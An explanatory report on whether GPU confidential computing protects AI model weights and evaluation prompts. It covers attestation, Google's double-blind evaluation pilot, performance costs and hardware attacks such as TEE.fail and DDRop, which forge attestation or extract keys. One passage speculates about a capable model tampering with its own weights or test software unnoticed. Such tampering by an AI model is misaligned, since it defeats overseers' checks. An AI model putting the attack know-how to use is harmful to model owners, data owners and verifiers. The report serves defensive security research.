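# Whether confidential computing can protect AI model weights and user data together, and what power, heat and timing still reveal

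## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that keep a running program and its data secret from the owner of the machine. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but the processor has to work on unencrypted values, so an administrator can normally read whatever a program holds in memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in an enclave (or trusted execution environment), a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the operating system and the administrator cannot read. Enclaves were first built for ordinary processors. With its Hopper generation, NVIDIA extended them to GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, which is called GPU confidential computing. The customers named in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* include Apple, for its Private Cloud Compute service,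 and Dell and SpaceXAI, for models installed on customers' own premises.

To run an AI model, a chip needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the user's prompt unencrypted in the same place at the same time. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) considers them too immature for the scale of AI inference. If the weights and the prompt belong to different organizations that each want to keep theirs secret, both must therefore still be decrypted in one place, and the enclave is the proposed place.

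### The four parties

The model owner built or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret. The architecture is the model's structure, meaning its layer types, the number and width of its layers, and the number of attention heads. The data owner supplies prompts, documents or test questions and wants to keep them and the model's answers secret. The operator runs the machine and has physical access to it. A cloud company in this position wants to show its customers that it cannot read their weights or data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that each party treats the others as possible attackers.

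One organization often fills two of the roles. A hospital that runs a licensed model in its own server room is both data owner and operator. This leaves the model owner in a much weaker position than if the operator were a cloud provider with a reputation to protect. Google has run a double-blind pilot that kept a model and a set of test questions secret from each other's owners.

A verifier is an outside party, such as an inspector under a law or treaty, that wants proof of what a machine is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which conceals a computation, from computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Enclaves are meant to provide both. The verifier needs integrity, but the model owner and data owner are unlikely to admit a verifier unless the inspection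 preserves confidentiality.

### How a processor and a GPU become one enclave

NVIDIA has published only an outline of its confidential computing design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) fills in much of the rest for the H100, a Hopper GPU. The researchers instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted messages between components and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

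The GPU cannot form an enclave alone, so it has to join a confidential virtual machine on the ordinary processor. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that the operator's control program, the hypervisor, can start and stop. Under AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own encryption key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts everything the machine writes to the memory chips.

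When the GPU powers up, it goes through secure boot, in which a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. A firewall then blocks the host's access to the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 megabytes of register space from outside, four bytes at a time. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what each of them does.

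NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, next performs a key exchange with the GPU. The operator can tap the link between them, but the two sides derive a shared secret without sending it over that link. They then use the secret to compute separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.

Attestation is a statement, signed by a key rooted in the chip, that identifies the hardware and software in the enclave. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a signing key from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, then signs a report of 64 records, each containing a cryptographic hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. Software in the virtual machine follows the certificates back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA whether any have been revoked, and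 compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

At this point, no secret has entered the machine. The weights are stored encrypted, and a key management service holds the key. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation document. The service checks the document and, if it matches an approved program, encrypts the weight key so that only this enclave can decrypt it. A data owner can make the same check before sending a prompt. But if the key service belongs to the operator's own cloud, the operator can in principle bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave.

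Once work begins, data pass between the processor and GPU through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the operator can see. The sender encrypts the data and places the ciphertext in the buffer. The receiver copies it out, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it. Both sides advance a counter with every message, so the receiver rejects a replayed message. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can also encrypt the link directly where the processor supports this. Inside the GPU, the data go into a protected region of memory that the host cannot reach. The arithmetic units cannot access anything outside that region, and the copy engines encrypt whatever leaves it. When a model is spread over several GPUs, data also pass between them. Eight-GPU Hopper servers leave this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it.

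Gu and colleagues found that this machinery protects the contents of messages better than their metadata. Queue positions and message headers passed between the driver and GPU were in plain text in the staging buffer. Among 4,394 logged memory transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could estimate size from delay. The researchers did not reconstruct a model or a prompt from this information. Weights and user data pass through closed NVIDIA software, and the researchers could offer only informed speculation about that path.

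### What everyone has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for these promises to hold. For SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) includes its chip, the security processor on it, and the confidential virtual machine. It treats the hypervisor, the host's BIOS, other virtual machines and all plug-in devices as hostile. Using a GPU adds NVIDIA's firmware and driver to the trusted computing base, and in practice NVIDIA as a company, since it issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also gets access to the GPU, because that virtual machine holds the keys.

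The program in the enclave is also part of the trusted computing base, and attestation identifies the program without showing that it is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want its source code open to every party, with a way to confirm that the compiled file matches the source, such as each party building it independently and comparing the results. They also recommend a generic program that can load many different models. This suits the model owner, but the program has the same measurement whichever model it loads. A verifier who cares about the model, or how it is being used, therefore needs the attested program to record more than its own identity.

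### Why encryption does not hide power, heat or time

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information about it. Enclaves leave side channels open because encrypting memory changes the values on an exposed wire but not the number of multiplications the chip has to carry out. In the memory protection that Intel (2026) describes, the encryption engine sits on the path to external memory, and data inside the chip stay in plain text. A GPU likewise computes on decrypted weights. Circuits draw current when they switch, the current turns into heat, and more operations take more time.

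Take a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 12 identical layers and a width of 1,024, meaning that each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through as a list of 1,024 numbers. Feed it a prompt of 512 tokens. In every layer:

- the attention block first multiplies each token by four matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, about 2.1 billion multiply-and-add steps in all;
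- it then compares the tokens with one another and mixes them, about 0.5 billion steps;
- the feed-forward block multiplies each token by two matrices that are four times larger, about 4.3 billion steps;
- normalization steps in between read and write half a million numbers but do only a few operations on each.

The arithmetic units run at full capacity, then sit partly idle while data moves through memory. This pattern repeats 12 times, once per layer, so with 24 layers it would repeat 24 times. Doubling the width of the layers would quadruple the computation in the matrix multiplications.

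Reading the prompt in this way is called the prefill phase. In the decode phase that follows, the model produces its answer one token at a time. The chip still has to fetch all 12.6 million weights of a layer, but it uses each weight for only one token, compared with 512 in prefill. Memory traffic now dominates, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic define a model's architecture as essentially the precise order and layout of its mathematical operations. The load on the chip follows that same order and layout, so architecture is the natural thing to look for in a trace, a series of measurements over time. It may still be hard to find, because real GPUs overlap their steps, merge small operations and serve many users in one batch. A layer this small also lasts well under a millisecond, so a slow sensor would blur all twelve layers into one hump.

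### Four different secrets

"The model leaked" can mean several things, which differ greatly in size. The figures below are all for the same small transformer and exclude its vocabulary table.

| Secret | Who has a stake in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model owner wants them hidden | 151 million numbers, about 300 megabytes at two bytes each |
| Architecture | Model owner wants it hidden | A few dozen numbers and design choices |
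| User's data | Data owner wants them hidden | 512 tokens of prompt, plus the answer |
| Class of work | Verifier may want it known; operator or model owner may not | One label: training, inference or other |

If a sensor leaked ten useful bits a second, an observer could learn the type of workload almost at once and the model's architecture within minutes, but copying the weights would take more than seven years. Evidence that an observer can tell training from inference therefore does not show that they can steal the model, and recovering the layer count does not put anyone's prompt at risk.

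Encryption keys are an exception to this ordering. A 256-bit key is tiny, but if it unlocks the weight file, anyone who has both can read the weights. AMD (2026) acknowledged a processor attack called PowerHooK, from researchers at Graz University of Technology, that recovers bytes of an AES key from inside an encrypted virtual machine. The attack makes the processor replay stretches of the victim's code until coarse power readings are clear enough to reveal those bytes.

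### The vendors' threat model

A threat model states which attackers a product is meant to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks, replayed data, rollback to older software, cryptographic attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as placing a recording device on the link between processor and GPU. They exclude denial of service, since an operator can always cut the power, and "sophisticated physical attacks". One example from Gu and colleagues is opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or memory.

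NVIDIA's stated goals include stopping interposers, devices inserted between a chip and its memory modules, from leaking data. But AMD and Intel are responsible for protecting the processor's memory, and both exclude these attacks. AMD puts attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope because they are very complex and require local access. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption does not cover interposer attacks. After the TEE.fail researchers attacked current memory this way, AMD announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). So a customer who reads only NVIDIA's goals will expect more protection from the combined system than AMD and Intel promise.

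Vendors protect against only some side channels. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, because they could reveal what a program is doing, and limits remote management to anonymous readings of card health. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether those readings include power and temperature. In 2020, AMD offered no protection against fingerprinting, which means working out which code a virtual machine runs from its memory access patterns or performance counters. It argued that the data is usually the sensitive part, and that knowing which version of a database program is running matters less. That seems right for a web shop's database, but it fails for a model owner whose architecture is secret, or for anyone hoping to hide what kind of work they are running. AMD has since added features to its Zen 5 processors that address part of the problem, as AMD's *SNPeek*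 notes, but the company still classes the underlying tracing techniques as out of scope.

To counter PowerHooK, AMD provides a setting that stops the hypervisor from reading the processor's power use, and advises developers to write code whose timing and power use do not depend on secrets. The setting only closes a software interface, so the operator, who owns the supply cable, can still put a meter on it. The coding advice suits a short encryption routine, but making every layer of a transformer draw the same current for the same time would continuously waste power on useless work.

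These exclusions suit a customer who rents from a large cloud and worries about a rogue administrator or a compromised hypervisor. They fit badly when the operator is the adversary and has the machine in its own building. A model owner who ships weights to a customer faces that situation, and a treaty inspector might too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights that requires enclaves with protection against physical attack for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. Vendors do not promise all of that protection in their threat models. Intel tells those who rely on its platforms to find out how the hardware is physically protected, so locks, guards and seals have to cover the physical attacks that encryption does not stop.

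## A live test with a secret model and secret questions

A benchmark loses its value once a model has trained on the questions. An evaluator who tests a company's model through its public interface sends that company every question in readable form, and relies on contracts and no-logging promises to keep the questions out of future training data. Questions can also leak by accident. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Evaluators could run the model on their own machines if they had the weights, but companies rarely hand them over. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs privacy for both the company and the evaluator, and that existing methods serve evaluators especially badly.

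*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google and four partners had tried to solve this with an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model small enough to fit on one GPU. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran another evaluation with its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

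### From attestation to results

The enclave was a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with Intel TDX protecting the processor's memory and a single NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Google therefore both owned the model and operated the enclave. Hiding the prompts from Google, which owned the machine, was harder than hiding the weights from the evaluators, who had no access to the building.

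PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinates the two sides. The procedure runs as follows:

1. One party starts the virtual machine and pays for it, which gives it a single privilege, the power to switch the machine off. Each side then requests the enclave's attestation and checks it before sending anything secret.
2. If the two sides need to fit their programs together, each can upload a fake model or fake question set for the other to practise on.
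3. Each side uploads its real files and code over an encrypted connection. Google streamed in the Gemini weights, and AVERI supplied the prompts in encrypted form.
4. Each side reads the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and releases the results to whichever side the two agreed on beforehand. AVERI decrypted the answers and its own staff judged them. The enclave then shuts down.

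According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

### Why two users are harder to protect than one

A bank that runs its own program in a rented enclave already trusts the program and only needs to keep the cloud company out. In the pilot, two users with opposed interests shared one enclave, and the program inside had to read both their secrets. If that program had copied the prompts and sent them to Google, the hardware would have protected it as it did so. Whether each side's files stay secret from the other therefore depends on the code.

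Trask and colleagues start from a textbook puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can write a short program that compares two numbers, prints the winner and deletes everything. Each reads the program, checks that the enclave is running exactly that program, and submits a balance. This works because the program itself contains nothing secret.

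An AI evaluation is harder because each side would have to approve code that it is not allowed to read. Google's inference code shows how the model is built, and an evaluator's grading code may reveal its methods. The proposed solution relies on even secret programs being made of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that anyone can look up in an open-source library like PyTorch. A party shows most of its code and blacks out the sensitive lines. A tool called syft-restrict then certifies that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side learns which functions the code may use but not their arrangement, which is essentially the architecture.

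The approved list helps protect the evaluator's prompts by controlling where data can go. If Google's hidden code has no route to the network and only the evaluator can decrypt the answers, the prompts have no obvious way out. The list protects the model owner less, because the evaluator's code produces a result that is supposed to leave the enclave, and ordinary copying and adding can pack weights into that result as easily as a score. Trask and colleagues say that the list for evaluators should exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but whether copying an array leaks anything depends on what is in the array. A cautious model owner would also want to read the code that prepares the result, or limit the result's size. Such a list also can't stop hidden code from signaling through how long it runs, which an operator can measure from outside.

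### Where secrecy and checking collided

The pilot did not fully follow this procedure. Redaction works when a company's secrets lie in how it combines public operations, but Gemini's inference code also uses proprietary versions of some operations. Rebuilding the model from public components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code could not be inspected or put on the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. As a result, code that Google had written and AVERI could not check was able to read the prompts inside the enclave.

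One possible remedy is to confine such code without reading it. Open-source software around it would pass prompts in and answers out, and block every other connection. The pilot had part of this arrangement, since Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. But Trask and colleagues do not describe a barrier that would have stopped the server from opening other channels.

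The operating system raised a different problem. Google publishes the system's source code and the measurements that a genuine copy should produce, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody else can rebuild an identical copy, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm for themselves that the published source produces the published measurements. Publishing the key would let anyone sign a doctored system as Google's. This problem looks easier to resolve, because the key is needed only for signing. If Google kept the signature separate from the measured files, outsiders could rebuild those files without the key.

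Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the design that Trask and colleagues set out, every participant independently checks the chip manufacturer's signature and compares the measurements, so nobody has to trust a central service. An evaluator could check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures without seeing Gemini's code, which would remove part of the reliance on Google. But a valid signature does not show that the measured program is harmless. To judge that, the evaluator must inspect the code or rely on someone who has, and for the proprietary parts only Google's assurance was available.

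These shortfalls add up because they all require evaluators to trust Google more. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, however, Google could in principle have obtained the prompts without Intel's or NVIDIA's help, either through the unread code or by vouching for a false measurement. The announcement by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong if Google is the suspected attacker. The claim is more reliable if the concern is an engineer accidentally saving test questions to a log that is later used for training. Such accidents are a large part of the contamination problem, so the pilot still improved on sending the prompts through Google's ordinary interface.

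### The 2024 trial and the generic loader

OpenMined had already tried the idea with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, 2024). Neither side risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, so the operator was a third company with no stake in the evaluation.

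Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. Participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. Two years later, Trask, Messing and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

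In the 2024 trial, both parties could read and sign all the code that would run in the enclave, but the researcher could see the model's full architecture. In 2026, by contrast, Google kept its proprietary code secret, and the evaluators had to accept code they could not read. Neither trial combined a secret architecture with code that both sides could check.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that keeps secrets out of the code, because anyone who obtained the code could reverse-engineer it. The loader receives the model's architecture as encrypted data, together with the weights. This is meant to let a data owner inspect the program that will handle its prompts without learning how the model is built.

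They also warn that the arrangement fails if one interested party controls the build, because the others cannot tell what that party has added. If the parties cannot all reproduce the build, they can compare the finished program with its source using binary-analysis tools, or adopt a program that an outside project has built and checked. Another option, sharing the source code only between the model owner and the cloud provider, would not have helped AVERI because Google was both.

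A generic loader seems the better design for a model made of standard parts, but it can run only the operations it already contains. If a model needs a proprietary operation, its owner must either publish the operation in the loader or send it as hidden code, which brings back the problem that Google and AVERI faced. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer a reference design but do not report running a production model in it. Google needed to run a production model and could not remove its proprietary operations within the project.

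### Nobody attacked the pilot

The 2026 pilot showed that the system runs on hardware anyone can rent. It also showed, as the 2024 trial could not, that a large AI company, a government institute and a benchmark provider were willing to put real secrets into it. That is a substantial result, given how much of the effort went into approvals.

The test provides almost no evidence that the system would withstand an attack. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who all work for participating organizations, report no attempt to steal the weights or the prompts. They also don't publish scores or the number of prompts. Everyone was cooperating, and if hidden code had copied the prompts, the evaluation would have looked the same. A security test would need people trying to cheat. One team could take Google's role and try to smuggle prompts out through unread code, while another took the evaluator's role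 and tried to hide weights in the results.

Even a conventional security review is a large job. NCC Group (2025) examined Private AI Compute, a separate Google system for processing users' data in the cloud. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the work, which included reviewing source code. The review did not cover the underlying confidential computing platform, which is built on AMD's technology.

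It also seems doubtful that the enclave would catch a highly capable future model tampering with its own weights or test software. Trask, Messing and the rest of the pilot team speculate that the enclave's measurements would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the enclave they describe takes its measurements when software loads, and they warn that an administrator with login access could change the code after the enclave has signed its report. A model that altered a running program would exploit the same gap. To catch it, the system would have to keep measuring the software while it runs.

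### What confidential mode costs

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential mode at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. The exact slowdown matters much more when enclaves protect everyday use of a model than in a one-off evaluation, where even a run that took twice as long would be acceptable.

In June 2026, two groups published measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, each comparing the same workload with confidential mode on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers the B200, and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) covers the B300. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, a company that runs all its models in enclaves. SGLang and vLLM, in the table below, are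 widely used programs for serving language models.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, standard SGLang | 34–39% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, patched SGLang | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, patched SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
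| The same, with answers of 256 tokens | 14% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight GPUs, Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM, one short request at a time | 118% longer wait between tokens | Verma and Drean |
| The same, with 32 long requests at once | 49% longer wait between tokens | Verma and Drean |
| Eight GPUs, training with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight GPUs, fine-tuning all weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 21% lower throughput | Verma and Drean |
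| The same model, fine-tuning a small add-on only | 30% lower throughput | Verma and Drean |

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) had already found this on the H100, except in programs that let the processor and GPU share one memory space, where encrypted transfers slowed the computation drastically. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data or instructions between chips, so it depends heavily on how often the software does this.

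Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time needed to send the GPU one instruction to start a computation from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12. When they ran a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM, each decoding step required about 185 such instructions and normally took 4.51 milliseconds. The added delay per instruction would therefore lengthen each step by roughly 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 they observed. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test where the whole step could be recorded, confidential mode slowed it by 4%, compared with 141% when the processor sent each instruction separately.

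The very high single-GPU figures have another cause. After each step, the CPU has to read back the token the GPU chose. Standard SGLang normally prepares the next step during this small transfer, but in confidential mode it waits for the transfer to finish. The GPU sits idle during the wait, and in one test its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. Handing the transfer to a separate worker removes most of the delay, so the gap between 39% and under 1% on one GPU comes mainly from software.

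Published figures differ partly because they use different units. In the vLLM example, each step took about 50% longer, which is equivalent to 33% fewer tokens per second. The figures also depend on the workload, because a fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the time when each step does more work, as it does with many simultaneous users. Careless measurement can also produce a large error. Asad and Grunseid first recorded a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was about 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. Most of Verma and Drean's inference figures come from a single run in each mode, so small differences between their results mean little.

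GPUs working together must also exchange partial results. Both groups found that confidential mode added about 10 to 15 microseconds to a small exchange on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to encrypting the links between GPUs. But Verma and Drean note that confidential mode still adds 9 to 13 microseconds on the older Hopper GPUs, which leave those links unencrypted. This suggests that most of the delay comes from setting up each exchange. Their comparison is the better evidence for small exchanges. For large transfers, Blackwell lost 11% of its bandwidth and Hopper 6%, so encryption may account for part of Blackwell's loss.

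Operators can reduce this loss by splitting a model across fewer GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid used four GPUs instead of eight for the 229-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU output.

An evaluation enclave starts empty and must load the whole model, which takes extra time. Verma and Drean found that the normally fastest route from processor to GPU slowed from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. At those speeds, a terabyte of weights would take between a minute and a half and just over four minutes to load, compared with 18 seconds normally. That delay is tolerable for a single test, but it adds up for a service that frequently starts new machines.

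The largest models need several servers, and Trask, Messing and colleagues name such clusters as their next goal. Neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows such clusters. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data traveling to another server must pass through the CPU at each end.

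## Attacks that break the enclave or its attestation

Nobody tried to cheat in Google's pilot, but academic teams have attacked the kinds of processor that such pilots run on. Some attacks read secrets out of a genuine enclave. Others forge the attestation report, which usually does more damage. Owners rely on that report when deciding whether to release weights and prompts, so an attacker who can forge it may receive both on an unprotected machine.

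### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory deterministically, so the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus twice. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) calls deterministic encryption a major root cause of the recent physical attacks.

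If a program keeps storing the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, an observer on the memory wires sees only two different ciphertexts, one for each answer. The observer cannot decrypt them, but once they know which answer one ciphertext stands for, they can work out all the others. The same method works on any value that comes from a short list.

Digital signatures can produce such a list. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer draws a fresh secret number k for each signature and publishes two numbers, r and s, where

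s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here d is the signer's private key, z comes from the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who checks the signature knows everything in the equation except k and d, so learning k is enough to solve for d. Many programs process k a few bits at a time and fetch a prepared value from a small table for each group. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 fetches. An observer who can match the ciphertext of each fetched value to one of the 16 entries learns all of k, and so the private key, from a single signature.

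Model weights are much harder to recover with this method. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so each block holds eight two-byte weights and can take too many values for anyone to compile a dictionary of them. The keys that protect the weights are easier to recover.

A processor could prevent the repetition by mixing in a counter that changes with every write. Intel's earlier SGX enclaves for PCs had this protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped it to reach a terabyte on servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in current processors. They expect attacks on the memory wires to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

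### TEE.fail

Later attacks built on two from 2025 that targeted servers with the older DDR4 memory. According to Intel, WireTap recorded memory traffic from Intel's SGX enclaves and built a dictionary from the repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM secretly redirected memory addresses so that the processor read back old ciphertext. According to Keysight (2025), Battering RAM's developers used this to make AMD's security processor issue a valid attestation for a virtual machine with a backdoor.

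TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, extended the dictionary method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker places an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The attack required more than physical access. The device could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, so the researchers also modified the operating system kernel to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. They then forced the processor to keep sending that data to memory instead of holding it in its cache, as it normally would. An intruder with an interposer would struggle to do this, but the server's operator controls both the building and the kernel.

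On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies each machine's attestation keys. Intel's own checks rated these servers "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, so the owners had no missing update to install. With that key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports for software running outside an enclave on any computer. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports an attack time of about 15 minutes and describes a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at the highest level.

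The forgery also defeated GPU confidential computing without breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Software inside the confidential virtual machine normally checks the GPU's report, which links the GPU to that virtual machine. Once the attackers could falsely claim to be running this software, the check no longer proved that link. They tested two applications built on Dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, including a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their GPU work ran without any protection.

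Google's pilot relied on the same pairing of TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. A cloud provider willing to tamper with one of its own servers could use TEE.fail to break such an enclave without colluding with the chip manufacturer.

Repairing attestation would not be enough, because attackers can also take secrets directly from an enclave. Secret Network, a blockchain system, keeps a master key in enclaves on many machines, and Chuang and colleagues extracted what they needed to obtain it from one enclave without forging a report. A key that decrypts model weights could be exposed in the same way if the program handles it in a repeating pattern. The researchers also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. That feature stops software from reading the encrypted memory,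 but a device attached to the memory wiring bypasses the processor's access controls. The attack targeted the widely used OpenSSL library. Its signing code takes the same time whatever the key, but that does not stop an attacker from recognizing values by their ciphertexts.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a passive device on the memory wires may leave no trace.

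### DDRop

Deterministic memory encryption also fails to guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor cannot tell whether the data it decrypts is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits this gap with an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write and hides the loss from the processor. The processor later reads the old value and decrypts it without error.

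The parts for DDRop's board cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten, excluding labor and development. The board runs at full memory speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down. The attacker must already control the hypervisor and BIOS. Fitting the board takes minutes and requires one visit, after which the attacker can do everything else through software. The attack affects Intel TDX, Intel's server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 machines, even if the victim's program has no bugs.

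The most serious results concern TDX. Trusted Intel firmware maintains the tables that say which memory belongs to which virtual machine, and it blanks each new table before use. By dropping the blanking writes, De Meulemeester and colleagues left content of their own choosing in the table. A virtual machine under their control could then reach any address in the server's memory. They used this access in two ways:

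- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory in plain text. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original settings, and the victim kept running with an unchanged attestation status.
- They overwrote the launch measurement of their own virtual machine, the record of what software it started with. The processor then signed a valid report saying that a machine with a backdoor was running the approved program.

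TDX has an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check. It stops the debug attack but doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement in an attestation report, because the attacker's virtual machine changes data under its own key. The forgery is therefore the more troubling result. On AMD, DDRop can also make a protected machine continue with stale data, but the forgery was shown only on TDX.

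According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read its data. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication, although both companies exclude interposer attacks from their threat models.

### Attacks that need no visit to the machine

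Some recent attacks run entirely in software, so vendors cannot dismiss them as requiring physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD SEV-SNP. The processor's internal network normally carries the security processor's reads and writes to memory. The attack reroutes them to a device that the attacker controls, so the security processor proceeds as though it had set up the memory protections when it has not. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets privileged software recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

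These attacks require control of the host software, which enclaves are explicitly meant to withstand. When the manufacturer can issue a fix, they are easier to contain than interposer attacks, because attestation reports include firmware versions and customers can refuse machines with old ones. This does not protect customers who do not check the version, or who check before the manufacturer knows about the flaw.

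### How well the GPU link holds up

Gu and colleagues also checked where data moving between the processor and GPU stay protected. Before NVIDIA introduced confidential mode, researchers had reconstructed neural networks by intercepting unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues judge that encryption now makes this harder. They found no sign that the contents of the ordinary memory transfers they examined leaked or could be altered. GPU fault reports were also encrypted, and an observer could learn only that a new fault had occurred.

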